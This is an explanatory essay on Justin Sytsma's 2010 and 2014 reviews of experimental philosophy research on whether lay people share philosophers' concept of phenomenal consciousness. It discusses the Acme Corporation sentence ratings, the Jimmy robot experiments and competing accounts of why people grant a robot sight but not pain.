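# Justin Sytsma's review articles on how ordinary people attribute consciousness

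## What do the two reviews ask, and why does it matter what ordinary people think?

People attribute mental states all the time, as when they say that a neighbour is angry, a dog wants its dinner or a baby is in pain. Psychologists call the everyday understanding of minds behind such judgments folk psychology. Since about 2008, philosophers and psychologists have used surveys to study how people apply this understanding to experience, such as whether they believe that a company can feel regret or a robot can see colours. This work is part of experimental philosophy, which applies empirical methods to philosophical questions.

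Justin Sytsma is an experimental philosopher who was an associate professor at Victoria University of Wellington, New Zealand, in 2018 (American Philosophical Association blog, *Recently Published Book Spotlight*). He has run many of the experiments on how people attribute experience and has reviewed the field twice.

His first review, *Folk Psychology and Phenomenal Consciousness* (2010), appeared in *Philosophy Compass*, which publishes overviews for philosophers who want to follow work outside their specialism. The second, *Attributions of Consciousness* (2014), appeared in *Wiley Interdisciplinary Reviews: Cognitive Science*, whose readers include psychologists and neuroscientists as well as philosophers. Both reviews depend on a technical concept, phenomenal consciousness, which most of the people surveyed have never heard of.

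### Pain, seeing red and the hard problem

Philosophers call a mental state phenomenally conscious when there is "something it is like" to be in it. For example, the pain of a stubbed toe hurts, and the red of a ripe tomato looks a certain way to someone who sees it. The painfulness of the pain and the redness of the red are examples of phenomenal qualities, also called qualia.

Beliefs are the usual contrast. In *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2018) gives the example of his belief that Paris is in France. When he is not thinking about it, he still has the belief, but there is nothing it is like to have it.

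The concept covers states that otherwise have little in common. In *Phenomenological Obviousness and the New Science of Consciousness* (2009), Sytsma lists perceptual experiences such as hearing a note, bodily sensations such as nausea, and felt emotions such as happiness. On the philosophers' account, these states all have phenomenal qualities, and those qualities are in the mind. The redness that interests the philosopher, for example, belongs to the experience of seeing a tomato, whether or not the tomato itself is red.

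This leads to the hard problem, which Chalmers named in 1995 and defines in *Is the hard problem of consciousness universal?* as the problem of explaining how and why physical processes give rise to consciousness. A neuroscientist may be able to explain how nerves register damage to the toe, how the leg jerks back and how the brain stores the memory, but the hard problem of explaining why any of this hurts would remain.

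### Why lay opinion comes into it

Many writers think we need no argument to believe in phenomenal consciousness. Sytsma and Fischer, in *‘Experience’, Ordinary and Philosophical*, collect examples: Daniel Stoljar calls conscious experience "phenomenologically obvious", that is, obvious from experience itself, and Amy Kind holds that "our every experience reveals" the existence of qualia. Scientists make similar claims. Sytsma quotes the Nobel laureate Gerald Edelman, who held that "we all know what consciousness is". In *Does the Folk Concept of Phenomenal Consciousness Exist?*, Michał Wyrwa (2022) uses the name "obviousness claim" for the view that anyone who has experiences can tell from them that phenomenal consciousness exists.

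Opponents of qualia have often made a similar assumption about ordinary people. In *Dennett's Theory of the Folk Theory of Consciousness*, Sytsma (2010) shows that Daniel Dennett, a leading critic of qualia, took ordinary people to believe that the colours they see are phenomenal qualities. Both sides therefore relied on a claim about what ordinary people think, which surveys could check.

Sytsma's 2009 article contains the argument that makes such surveys relevant. It runs as follows.

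1. Philosophers and scientists offer the obviousness of phenomenal consciousness as a reason to believe in it. The reason has force because it calls on ordinary experience and on no theory.
2. Lay people (people with little or no training in philosophy or consciousness research) have the same experiences. If experience alone makes phenomenal consciousness obvious, it should be obvious to them too, and they should have the concept of it, even if they have no word for it.
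3. People who have the concept should treat feeling pain and seeing red alike, because both are textbook cases. If they think that something lacks phenomenal consciousness, they should deny it both states.
4. If lay people regularly grant one state and deny the other, they probably lack the concept, and the appeal to obviousness loses support.

Sytsma thinks philosophers' reports cannot settle the matter because philosophers may be drawing on theory without noticing it. Lay people are a better test because they have the same experience but no philosophical training.

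The concept of phenomenal consciousness treats the saltiness of a potato chip as a quality of a mental state. Sytsma argues that for phenomenal consciousness to be obvious, this must be evident when we taste the chip, not only that the chip tastes salty. A person could know the taste perfectly well and take the saltiness to be a quality of the chip.

Sytsma relies most on an experiment that he ran with the philosopher Edouard Machery and reported in *Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience*. Lay people tended to say that a simple robot saw red but to deny that it felt pain, whereas philosophers tended to deny both. Sytsma and Machery (2011) later made the modest claim, in *On the Relevance of Folk Intuitions*, that their findings undermine "a common justification" for believing that the hard problem is real.

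### What the argument leaves standing

The modesty is justified, because something can exist without being obvious. Most people, for example, never notice the blind spot in each of their eyes. If lay people turned out to have no concept of phenomenal consciousness, they could still be phenomenally conscious. Everybody could also share a concept that applies to nothing.

There are other reasons for believing in phenomenal consciousness, which Sytsma set aside in 2009 for lack of space. One of the best known, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Hard Problem of Consciousness* presents it, is that we can easily conceive of a creature that matches a human being in every physical and functional respect but lacks consciousness. A physical explanation therefore seems to leave something out. Philosophers who find this persuasive could accept every survey result and keep their view. But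 only someone with the concept of phenomenal consciousness can carry out this thought experiment, so they could no longer claim that every thoughtful person already sees the point.

Sytsma and Fischer say explicitly that a gap between philosophical and ordinary usage is not a problem in itself. Physicists, for example, use "work" in a technical sense that differs from the everyday one. The gap is a problem only for people who defend the existence of phenomenal consciousness by saying that everybody already recognises it.

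The best reply to Sytsma is that something can be obvious in experience without affecting how people sort things or use words. English has two sounds spelled "th", one in "thin" and one in "this". Many native speakers have never noticed the difference, though they have heard it all their lives. It becomes plain when they put a finger on their throat while saying the two words, but a survey a minute earlier might have found no sign that they drew the distinction. Phenomenal consciousness could likewise be present in every experience and easy to overlook because it is always there.

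Some facts about language support this reply. Kevin Reuter, in *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness*, points out that everyday English has no word for phenomenal consciousness. People talk about joy, itches and colours, but seldom about the general category that includes all three. In a large database of conversations with children and adolescents, Reuter found "hurt" 4,348 times and "itch" 43 times in the children's own speech. He found only one use of a word like "conscious", by a nine-year-old reading a story about a sick rabbit. Researchers therefore cannot simply ask people whether a robot is phenomenally conscious. They have to ask about pain and colours and infer the concept from the pattern of answers, and that inference can be wrong.

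Wyrwa reports a related reply from Chalmers, that people may have several phenomenal concepts, one for pain and another for colour experience, without a single concept that covers them all. Wyrwa answers that this may help with other questions but not with the obviousness claim, because the writers who make that claim say that the general feature is obvious. Wyrwa seems to read them correctly, though a philosopher could retreat to the weaker claim.

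Sytsma also answers this reply by noting that many believers in phenomenal consciousness have themselves tied it to common sense and ordinary words. Sytsma and Fischer cite Chalmers and Eric Schwitzgebel for the view that "experience" is an everyday term for it. But when Sytsma and Fischer examined samples of usage, they found that outside academic writing the word mostly refers to knowledge (as in years of teaching experience) or to public events (as in a trip that was a great experience). Uses that refer to mental states dominated only in the philosophy of mind. For colour, Sytsma also doubts that the feature is there to overlook, since red looks to be on the tomato and not in the viewer's mind.

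The comparison with "th" shows that we can't quickly infer what experience contains from survey answers. But if phenomenal consciousness becomes obvious only once somebody has pointed it out, the pointing out may itself introduce the theory. With "th", a finger on the throat settles the question, but nobody has an equivalent test for phenomenal consciousness. Wyrwa, who doubts that the existing experiments show much about the lay concept, faces the same difficulty, because researchers do not yet know how to direct people's attention to the phenomenal aspect of a state without also teaching them the idea.

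### Two questions in 2010

Sytsma opens the 2010 review by saying that psychologists who studied folk psychology had concentrated on beliefs and desires, so very little was known about how non-philosophers understand states such as pain. A burst of new research had begun to change this, and he groups it under two questions.

The moral question is whether people's attributions of experience are related to their judgments about whether someone has treated an entity rightly or wrongly. For example, do people who think lobsters feel pain also tend to think it wrong to boil them alive?

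The classification question is whether lay people divide mental states as philosophers do, into those that are phenomenally conscious and those that are not. For example, do they group pain, the smell of coffee and the sight of red together, separately from the belief that Paris is in France?

A yes to either the moral question or the classification question does not imply a yes to the other. A woman might object to boiling lobsters because she thinks it hurts them, yet have no category that puts pain together with seeing red. She may care about states that are unpleasant for the animal and think of seeing red as something a camera can do. A philosophy graduate might sort mental states exactly as the textbooks do but believe that people owe moral duties only to beings that can reason. His attributions of pain would then have no effect on his moral judgments.

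Part of the risk of confusion comes from the wording. The moral question concerns "the mental states that philosophers classify as phenomenally conscious", a classification that participants in a study may not share. A psychologist can put pain, fear and pleasure on a questionnaire, label them "experience" and find that the scores correlate with moral concern. This would not prove that lay people have the concept of phenomenal consciousness, because the researcher, not the participants, grouped those states together.

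In *How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness*, Sytsma and Machery set two conditions for showing that lay people have the concept of phenomenal consciousness. People must be willing to attribute the relevant states to some agents and not to others, and the difference must not simply reflect how the agents behave or function. Someone who denies that a stone feels pain, for example, might do so only because stones never flinch. Sytsma and Machery grant that people could have the concept and still apply it on the basis of behaviour. A study would then have trouble detecting the concept, so researchers have reason to be careful with negative results as well as positive ones.

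### One question in 2014

By 2014 the emphasis had changed. Sytsma begins the later review with the hard problem and the obviousness claim, which he gives as the reason for studying people's intuitions. He says he will discuss the philosophical concept of phenomenal consciousness and then review the research on whether lay people have that concept. This is a sharper version of the classification question. The stated plan does not include the moral question, which came first in 2010.

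Much more research had been published by the time of the later review. Wyrwa's table of survey experiments in this field includes six papers from 2008 to 2010, with 14 experiments, and eight from 2011 to 2014, with 25. The later review also covers work that was very recent at the time. Wyrwa refers readers to it for more on a 2014 study by Anthony Peressini, who explained to participants what an "experiencer" is before he questioned them. He may therefore have measured how well they used an idea they had just learned.

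After both reviews had appeared, Chalmers gave researchers another reason to study what ordinary people think. He proposed the meta-problem, which is to explain why we think there is a problem of consciousness. Sytsma and Ozdemir (2019), in *No Problem*, dispute how many people think this. If most people see no problem, the meta-problem is largely about explaining a belief among philosophers and scientists.

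### Sytsma's own stake

Sytsma reviews this field as a participant with a position to defend. In 2009, the year before the first review, he wrote of phenomenal consciousness that "there is no such phenomenon", and he presented his case against its obviousness as a step towards making that denial plausible. He is open about this connection in *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind*, where he recalls that Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz, whose 2008 article started the field, professed to have no ulterior motives, and adds that he and Machery had some.

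He also produced much of the evidence. Of the 39 experiments that Wyrwa lists up to 2014, 18 come from papers that Sytsma wrote or co-wrote. Any competent reviewer would have had to include them, but this means that in both reviews he was judging disputes he was part of.

Sytsma's data do not depend on his view of whether phenomenally conscious states are real. Reuter, who has run experiments on pain with him, assumes in his own survey of the field that they are. Sytsma and Machery first proposed that lay people sort mental states by whether they are pleasant or unpleasant. Sytsma later came to doubt this and replaced it with the naive account, on which people take colours to be qualities of objects and pains to be qualities of body parts. He has maintained throughout that lay people do not classify mental states as philosophers do. His argument that the existence of phenomenally conscious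 states is not obvious rests on this claim.

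## What do people say about the feelings of companies and simple robots?

The first experiments on how lay people classify mental states seemed to count against Sytsma's view. In 2008, Knobe and Prinz concluded, mainly from what people are willing to say about companies, that people who have never studied philosophy do have the concept of phenomenal consciousness.

### Acme Corporation

A company is a group agent, an organisation that people treat as a single agent. Readers find nothing odd when journalists write that a company wants to enter a market or has decided to close a factory. Knobe and Prinz asked whether people talk about companies' feelings just as readily. They first looked at existing texts. Reuter reports that phrases such as "Microsoft intends" and "Microsoft decides" were common, but phrases about Microsoft feeling happy or in pain did not occur.

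They then asked participants to rate ten sentences about a fictional firm, Acme Corporation, from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural"). Five sentences attributed states to Acme that philosophers do not count as phenomenally conscious, such as believing that profits will rise or wanting to change the corporate image. The other five attributed states that they do, such as experiencing great joy, feeling excruciating pain and vividly imagining a purple square. The average ratings that Sytsma and Machery reproduce range from 5.2 to 6.6 for the first group and from 2.1 to 4.7 for the second.

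Knobe and Prinz reasoned that people must think groups have minds of some kind, since people accept that a company believes, wants and intends things. But people resist saying that a company feels joy, depression or pain, or has mental images, all of which philosophers count as phenomenally conscious states. Lay people therefore seem to distinguish these states from other mental states, as philosophers do.

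To test whether people mean it literally when they say that a company wants something, the philosopher Adam Arico and his colleagues asked people to place sentences on a scale from "figuratively true" to "literally true". Participants tended to treat sentences such as "Some corporations want tax cuts" as literally true.

Knobe and Prinz also wanted to know why people are reluctant to attribute feelings to a company. One possible reason is that a company has no human body, so they described a chair that a sorceress had enchanted. It could think, plan, make requests and complain when nobody carried them out properly. When asked whether the chair could feel happy or sad, people gave an average answer of 5.6 out of 7, compared with 1.8 for Acme. People evidently don't think that feelings require a human body. Knobe and Prinz suggested that people may object to something more specific, such as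 an agent that consists of other agents.

Knobe and Prinz's last piece of evidence on companies was that people gave sentences lower ratings when they included the word "feeling". "Acme Corp. regrets its recent decision" received an average rating of 6.1, but "Acme Corp. is feeling regret" received only 2.8. The rating for being upset about a court ruling was 5.3, compared with 1.9 for "feeling upset". Knobe and Prinz concluded that people will attribute regret to a company but not the feeling of regret, and that the word "feeling" marks the phenomenal part.

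### Can a company smile?

Sytsma and Machery replied in 2009 that companies differ from people in more than phenomenal consciousness. A company cannot smile, laugh or wince. Someone who associates joy with smiling and laughing might find "Acme is experiencing great joy" weird for that reason alone, without any concept of phenomenal consciousness.

To make the point, they ran a study with students at the University of Pittsburgh. One group of 22 rated sentences about what Acme does. Half described things that companies do, such as suing a competitor or building a factory, and half described things that only individuals do, such as walking the dog or eating a burrito with hot sauce. The sentences about company behaviour averaged 6.5 and the others 1.5. Another 51 students rated Knobe and Prinz's original ten sentences, and the two kinds averaged 6.0 and 2.4. This reproduced the gap that Knobe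 and Prinz had found, but the gap was larger for the sentences about behaviour, where phenomenal consciousness is not at issue.

This shows only that behaviour could explain the original result. People might still reject the burrito because Acme has no mouth and the pain because Acme has no experiences. Sytsma and Machery conclude that the ten-sentence study provides no evidence that lay people have the concept. It would be fairer to call the evidence weak, because we would expect this result if people had the concept, but might also expect it if they did not.

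One result supports their explanation. The highest-rated of the five "phenomenal" sentences in their study was that Acme was experiencing a sudden urge to pursue internet advertising. It averaged 4.0, while the others averaged between 1.6 and 2.9. A company can act on an urge to advertise. If people simply refused to attribute experiences to Acme, that sentence should have sounded as odd as the rest.

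Knobe and Prinz had foreseen the objection. They argued that a company could easily have a state with the same functional role as depression, meaning the same typical causes and effects. Suppose a department at Microsoft monitors cash flow and warns the other departments when it falls too low. Those departments then stop their projects and reflect on their mistakes, much as a depressed person might withdraw and brood.

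Sytsma and Machery reply that what a company could do is irrelevant, because participants read only a sentence about Acme and had no reason to imagine such a department. They add that people may think of depression more concretely, as something that involves sleeplessness, changes in appetite and headaches. Their students rated "Acme Corporation has insomnia" 2.0 on average, close to the 1.9 they gave "Acme Corporation is getting depressed".

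They reply to the enchanted chair example in a similar way. The chair is a single individual that complains when things go wrong, and readers of a story about magic will probably assume it can also show happiness and sadness.

### The word "feeling"

The comparison between "regrets" and "is feeling regret" is harder to dismiss, because both sentences are about the same company. But Sytsma and Machery noticed another difference between the sentences, as only those without "feeling" specified what the company regretted or was upset about.

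They therefore moved the extra words to the sentences with "feeling". 51 students read either "Acme Corporation is feeling upset about the court's recent ruling" or "Acme Corporation is upset", with a similar pair for regret. This time the sentences with "feeling" scored slightly higher, but neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.06 for upset and 0.15 for regret).

The swap shows that the extra words matter. The new pairs are no better matched than the old ones, but together the two studies cover every combination. In the table, 2008 marks Knobe and Prinz's ratings and 2009 marks Sytsma and Machery's.

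| Acme... | Object stated | No object stated |
|---|---|---|
| is upset | 5.3 (2008) | 3.0 (2009) |
| is feeling upset | 3.9 (2009) | 1.9 (2008) |
| regrets | 6.1 (2008) | 3.2 (2009) |
| is feeling regret | 3.9 (2009) | 2.8 (2008) |

Stating what Acme is upset about or regrets raises the rating by between 1.1 and 2.9 points. But the word "feeling" also lowers it in all four matched comparisons, by between 0.4 and 2.2 points. The comparison is rough, because it mixes two samples and "Acme Corporation regrets" sounds incomplete. The Pittsburgh students may also have been stricter raters, which would exaggerate the effect of "feeling" in the first column and understate it in the second, but the drop appears in both. Knobe and Prinz may therefore have overestimated a real effect.

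Sytsma and Machery's third study did use a matched pair. Forty-eight students read about a stockbroker who defines depression as reduced activity in response to a bad situation, which gives time to reflect on mistakes. He uses the cash-flow example to explain that Acme is in this state, then concludes either that "Acme Corporation is depressed" or that "Acme Corporation is feeling depressed". The average ratings were 4.1 and 4.0, respectively.

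This is the best evidence against the idea that "feeling" always signals phenomenal consciousness. However, the study had only about a three-in-four chance of detecting a large difference and could easily have missed a small one. The broker's definition may also have removed the difference the study was meant to detect. Sytsma and Machery suspect that the students thought the broker was redefining a word. If so, the students may have applied the new definition to "feeling depressed" as well.

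Arico (2010) also questioned Knobe and Prinz's conclusion in *Folk psychology, consciousness, and context effects*, presenting new experiments and proposing the agency model. On this model, cues such as a face or interactive movement automatically dispose people to attribute many mental states. Wyrwa (2022) judges that Knobe and Prinz had not balanced their sentences and that the difference between phenomenal and other states disappeared in later studies with corrected designs. With the original ten sentences, however, the Pittsburgh students showed the same kind of difference as before.

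In a 2010 paper covering groups such as the Catholic Church and the pop group Destiny's Child, Bryce Huebner, Michael Bruno and Hagop Sarkissian compared Americans with people in Hong Kong. They found the same gap in both places, but the Hong Kong participants distinguished less sharply between groups and individuals. This suggests that answers about companies depend partly on how people think about groups, which is another reason to study the concept of phenomenal consciousness in some other way.

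### How to choose a better test case

Sytsma and Machery proposed that researchers compare two entities that they describe as behaving and functioning alike, so that differences in behaviour don't decide the answers. If the second entity is too unlike a human, as a company is, people may still be responding to differences in behaviour. If it is too similar, like the android Data in *Star Trek*, people may attribute to it everything they would attribute to a human. Sytsma and Machery wanted an entity between these extremes that could do what a person does when seeing red or feeling pain, but that someone with the concept of phenomenal consciousness would probably not credit with experience. They chose a simple robot that does not look human.

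They also proposed asking philosophers the same questions to check the materials. Most philosophers have the concept of phenomenal consciousness and should use it in their answers, so if they say that the human saw red and felt pain but the robot did neither, the robot is a suitable test case. The researchers could then ask whether lay people's answers match those of philosophers, which is easier than establishing directly whether lay people have the concept.

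Sytsma and Machery admit that using a robot does not remove the original difficulty. Even when a story describes a robot and a human doing the same thing, readers may assume that the human can do much more. Sytsma and Machery claim only that this difference is probably smaller than the one between a human and a company.

### Jimmy and the red box

The robot is called Jimmy. Sytsma based him on Shakey, a robot that the Stanford Research Institute developed in the late 1960s, and chose a picture that looks like a slimmer Shakey. In a later version of the story, Jimmy has a video camera, wheels and two grasping arms. His human counterpart, Timmy, is an ordinary undergraduate.

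Sytsma and Machery ran the experiment online with both philosophers and lay people. Each participant read a single story, about either the robot or the human. Wyrwa describes the two situations:

- **Seeing red.** The agent has to find the red box among a red, a blue and a green one and put it in front of the door. It does so, and participants answer the question of whether it saw red.
- **Feeling pain.** The agent has the same task but gets an electric shock from the red box and does not try to move it again. Participants answer the question of whether it felt pain.

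Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("clearly no") through 4 ("not sure") to 7 ("clearly yes").

The philosophers answered as Sytsma and Machery had predicted. They were willing to say that the human saw red and felt pain, but not that the robot did either. Lay people were more willing to say that the robot saw red than that it felt pain. Reuter reports that their average answers were 5.15 for seeing red and 2.54 for feeling pain.

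The earlier studies could not have produced this result because, as Reuter points out, they did not ask about seeing colours. Knobe and Prinz came closest with an item about Acme imagining, rather than seeing, a purple square. Their list could show that lay people treat pain and joy differently from belief, but not whether lay people put seeing red in the same category as pain, as the philosophical concept requires.

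The result also avoids part of the problem with companies. Someone who thinks robots are too unlike people to have any experiences should deny Jimmy both states, as the philosophers did. A general prejudice against machines cannot explain why lay people denied him only one. But sorting boxes may be better evidence of seeing than avoiding a box is of pain, and that could explain some of the difference between their answers.

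Lay people's average answer of 5.15 was little more than a point above "not sure", so they leaned towards saying that Jimmy saw red without being certain of it. Researchers disagree about what lay people meant by "saw red" and why they treated pain differently.

The finding has held up well. Researchers in the XPhi Replicability Project, who repeated 40 studies in experimental philosophy, again found lay people more willing than philosophers to say that the robot saw red. For later studies, Sytsma and Machery changed the target colour to blue, because a few participants had apparently taken "sees red" to mean "gets angry", and removed wording that made the robot sound human. Most lay people still said that Jimmy saw the colour. In another study, the researchers gave some participants a version of Jimmy with changing facial expressions on a screen. People tended to say that he saw blue and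 to deny that he felt pain, whether or not he had a face.

Sytsma wrote about these experiments with varying degrees of confidence. In their 2010 paper, Sytsma and Machery argue outright that philosophers and ordinary people do not conceive of subjective experience in the same way. Sytsma is more reserved in the abstract of the 2010 review, writing before turning to the new research that "it is not known" whether lay people classify mental states by phenomenal consciousness. In the abstract of the 2014 review, Sytsma writes that researchers "have begun to shed light" on how people understand these states. Neither abstract singles out the companies or the robot, or gives an answer. In *Experiencers and the Ambiguity Objection* (2018), Sytsma still calls the Jimmy results "preliminary evidence".

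### A human with a computer for a brain

When Sytsma asked people why the robot Jimmy could not feel pain, they tended to say that he was metal, mechanical or not biological. These answers concern what Jimmy is made of, not what he does. Huebner tested the influence of materials more directly in a 2010 study.

He described four characters: a human with a human brain, a human with a computer processor in place of a brain, a robot with a human brain and a robot with a processor. Each of the 95 participants read about one character and rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed that it had a certain belief (for example, that 2 + 2 = 4) and that it felt pain.

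Huebner found no significant difference between the four characters in ratings of belief, but the ordinary human scored significantly higher for pain than each of the other three. Of the 25 people who read about the human with a processor, 11 agreed that he felt pain, 8 disagreed and 6 did neither. Of the 23 who read about the robot with a human brain, 9 agreed that it felt pain and 7 disagreed.

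In a second experiment, with 109 participants, Huebner replaced pain with an emotion. The ordinary human again scored higher than the two characters with processors, but not significantly higher than the robot with a human brain.

Huebner's results lend some support to Knobe and Prinz's idea that physical make-up matters more for feelings than for beliefs. Replacing a man's brain with a processor made people less sure that he felt pain, but had no clear effect on whether they thought he could believe that 2 + 2 = 4. Huebner did not ask whether his characters could see colours, so he could not test whether ordinary people group seeing red with feelings such as pain.

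The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks from the separate results. Showing that physical make-up matters more for pain than for belief requires a significant difference between the two patterns, not just a significant effect for one and a non-significant effect for the other. In Huebner's data, the pattern for belief did not differ significantly from the pattern for pain (p = 0.13) or for emotion (p = 0.16).

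## Does the robot result show that ordinary people lack the concept of phenomenal consciousness?

The robot result is evidence that lay people lack the concept of phenomenal consciousness only if they meant by "saw red" what philosophers mean by it. Philosophers mean a state with a felt quality, but a lay person might mean only that the robot picked out the right box by its colour.

The philosophers' answers are a reason for caution, because even people who have the concept did not treat the two states exactly alike. They denied that Jimmy had either state, but they denied pain more firmly. In the figures that Wyrwa reproduces, their average was 3.48 for seeing red, only about half a point below "not sure", and 2.02 for feeling pain. The lay averages were further apart, but both groups were more willing to say that Jimmy saw red than that he felt pain.

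### Seeing and detecting

According to the ambiguity objection, which several philosophers have raised, lay people who say a robot "sees red" mean only that it detects red. Reuter explains that "seeing red" has an informational sense, being able to tell red from other colours by sight, and a phenomenal sense, which also requires a visual experience of red. Someone who has the concept of phenomenal consciousness could still say that the robot saw red, using the informational sense. The same person might deny that the robot felt pain, because "feeling pain" is harder to understand as mere detection.

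Sytsma and Machery replied that if people had understood the question in two ways, their answers should have formed two peaks, one near "clearly yes" and one near "clearly no", but the answers showed no such pattern.

To see how much this reply can explain, suppose that 100 people answer the question and that all of them have the concept of phenomenal consciousness. Suppose also that those who think the question is about detection choose answers from 4 to 7, and those who think it is about experience choose answers from 1 to 4.

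| Answer (invented data) | 50 think of detection, 50 of experience | 90 think of detection, 10 of experience |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (clearly no) | 20 | 4 |
| 2 | 15 | 3 |
| 3 | 10 | 2 |
| 4 (not sure) | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 10 | 18 |
| 6 | 15 | 27 |
| 7 (clearly yes) | 20 | 36 |
| Average | 4.0 | 5.6 |

With an even split, the answers pile up at both ends. When 90 people think of detection, the answers form one clear peak at the top, and a researcher would probably dismiss the few low ones as noise. The lack of a second peak is therefore evidence against an even split, but not against the possibility that nearly everyone was thinking of detection. This is a serious possibility, because readers learn nothing about Jimmy's vision from the story except that it lets him find the right box.

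Sytsma also reports that when participants explained their answers, they did not say what one would expect if many had answered yes merely to acknowledge that Jimmy processed information. In their 2019 study, Sytsma and Ozdemir asked some participants whether Jimmy "experienced" red, and the average answer did not differ significantly from the average when the question used "saw".

This is the better reply, because "experience" is the word philosophers use. But outside academic writing, people seldom use it to refer to mental states, so someone might say that a robot experiences red in much the same sense that a bridge experiences heavy traffic.

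In *Blurring Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience*, Peressini (2014) suspected that questions about a robot's experiences make sense only to people who already regard the robot as an experiencer. He therefore asked about experiencers separately from particular states. He told participants that experiencers have an "inner life", whereas thermostats, burglar alarms and bread machines respond to their surroundings without one. He concluded that lay people do have a conception of qualia, but that it differs from philosophers' conception because lay people think of qualia as physical.

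If Peressini is right, lay people may recognise felt qualities without seeing a hard problem. A study by Rodrigo Díaz also suggests this. According to Reuter, 81% of its participants thought that neural activity fully explains feelings of pain. In 2018, Sytsma answered that Peressini's data do not undermine the conclusion that Sytsma and Machery had drawn. Peressini agrees with them that the lay conception is not the philosophical one, but his evidence that people have any conception of qualia is weaker, because he had taught his participants what an experiencer is.

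### Offering people other words

Brian Fiala, Adam Arico and Shaun Nichols tested the ambiguity objection by giving people alternatives to "saw". They suspected that participants had said Jimmy saw red because that was their only way to acknowledge that he had registered the colour. They made the target green and asked participants to select every statement that seemed right: Jimmy detected green, saw green, located the green box, identified the green box or moved the red box. For the robot, 7 of 25 people (28%) selected "saw green", compared with 16 of 28 (57%) for the human, Timmy.

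Sytsma noticed that the figures for Timmy were odd. Timmy is an ordinary student who has just found the green box by looking for it, yet barely half the participants agreed that he saw green, and exactly half agreed that he detected it. Sytsma suspected that the list of statements had affected their answers, because some statements mentioned "green" and others "the green box". Participants may also have assumed that "detected" and "saw" meant the same and that one of the statements must be wrong, and so selected only "detected", which came first.

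He ran four follow-up studies with lay people, keeping each change as he added the next. The participant counts include those who read about Timmy.

| Study | What changed | Participants | Selected "saw" for Jimmy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiala, Arico and Nichols | | 53 | 28% |
| Follow-up 1 | More participants, lay people only, blue target | 90 | 42% |
| Follow-up 2 | "Saw the blue box" replaced "saw blue" | 100 | Just over half |
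| Follow-up 3 | "Saw" moved to the top of the list, "detected" to fourth | 85 | More than in follow-up 2 |
| Follow-up 4 | No "detected" option | 127 | A significant majority |

The rise from 28% to 42% was not statistically significant, but the rise from 28% to just over half was. In the last study, most participants said that Jimmy saw the box even though they could have said only that he located or identified it. This is good evidence that the design of the list caused the low figure. However, Sytsma recruited his participants through a website called Philosophical Personality, so they may have been more interested in philosophy than most people.

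The follow-ups do not rule out the ambiguity objection. A person who uses "saw" to mean "detected" should be willing to select both options, and in the third follow-up the two received about equal support. Sytsma thinks people treat the words as synonyms here. His opponents can accept this and add that the same people also know a phenomenal sense of "saw", which a story about sorting boxes gives them no reason to use.

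### First impressions and second thoughts

Fiala, Arico and Nichols were interested in Jimmy because they defend the agency model. In this model, cues such as a face or interactive movement automatically dispose people to attribute mental states, including pain, but slower, deliberate reasoning can then overrule that disposition.

The main evidence for the agency model comes from reaction times. In *The Folk Psychology of Consciousness* (2011), Adam Arico, Brian Fiala, Robert Goldberg and Shaun Nichols asked people to judge as fast as they could whether things such as insects, plants and artefacts had various mental states. People took longer to deny conscious states to things that typically show cues of agency, such as insects, than to things that do not. On the agency model, they need the extra time to suppress an automatic yes. But they may also hesitate because they are unsure whether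 an ant feels pain, whereas few are unsure about a lorry.

The robot Jimmy interacts with his surroundings and moves purposefully, so the agency model predicts that people will be inclined to say he feels pain. Survey participants denied that he does, and their answers followed the same pattern when Jimmy had a face, which added a third cue. Fiala, Arico and Nichols reply that participants have time to reflect and remember the common view that robots have no feelings. They expect this to make people deny robots mental states in general, but Sytsma points out that the common view applies to pain and emotion, not seeing.

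Unhurried answers about Jimmy therefore can't refute the agency model, and Sytsma does not want to refute it. If the automatic process attributes beliefs and pains alike, it doesn't follow the distinction philosophers draw between them, which fits his view that the distinction is not obvious.

Brian Talbot (2012) raised the opposite worry, that the original answers were too quick. He argued that only reflective judgments bear on whether lay people recognise phenomenal consciousness. Sytsma and Machery replied with three studies of whether Jimmy saw blue:

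- In one, participants also took the Cognitive Reflection Test, three puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. Their scores did not correlate with their answers about Jimmy.
- In another, participants took the test first, to put reflective people in a reflective mood. Most of those who solved at least one puzzle said that Jimmy saw blue.
- In the last, participants read the story in very poor print, which earlier research had found makes people think more carefully. Most still said that he saw blue.

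These results make it unlikely that people said yes out of carelessness. But people can think carefully about a robot without attending to their own experience, where phenomenal consciousness is supposed to be obvious.

### Why would people deny pain but not sight?

Sytsma and Machery's first answer was the valence account, which holds that people attribute states based on whether they are pleasant or unpleasant. Pain is unpleasant, while seeing a red box is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. The account also fits their finding that people denied that the robot, Jimmy, felt anger.

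Smells gave a more direct test, because a smell can be pleasant, unpleasant or neutral while the sense stays the same. Reuter reports that people were more willing to say that a robot smelled something neutral than that it smelled vomit or bananas. The valence account explains this difference well, but people who sort mental states by whether they are phenomenally conscious should treat all smells alike.

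Wesley Buckwalter and Mark Phelan objected in 2013 that these answers are about the robot rather than the nature of experience. In two experiments on smells and emotions, they found that people's attributions depended on the robot's function, not on whether the smell or emotion was pleasant. For example, a robot built to find spoiled food would need to smell rot, even though the smell is unpleasant. Jimmy likewise needs to see colours to sort boxes, but his job doesn't require him to feel pain.

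If this is right, the original result is weak evidence about whether people have the concept of phenomenal consciousness. Someone could have the concept and believe that robots have the experiences their work requires. But function is probably not the whole explanation, because Huebner's participants were less sure that a man felt pain if he had a processor instead of a brain, even though his job was no different.

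In *Revisiting the Valence Account*, Sytsma (2013) presented new evidence against the valence account and used the naive account to explain the answers about Jimmy instead. On the naive account, people think that the red is on the box for Jimmy to see, but that there is no pain in his body for him to feel when he gets a shock.

Experiments that don't involve robots also support the naive account. Reuter and Sytsma told participants about soldiers who show no sign of pain until the battle is over, and asked whether an injured soldier has pain during the battle that he does not feel, or has no pain. As Reuter reports, 70.2% chose unfelt pain. In another study, 65% accepted that a woman who felt a pain in her ankle might be hallucinating it. Most philosophers say that pain can be neither unfelt nor hallucinated, because to have a pain is to feel it.

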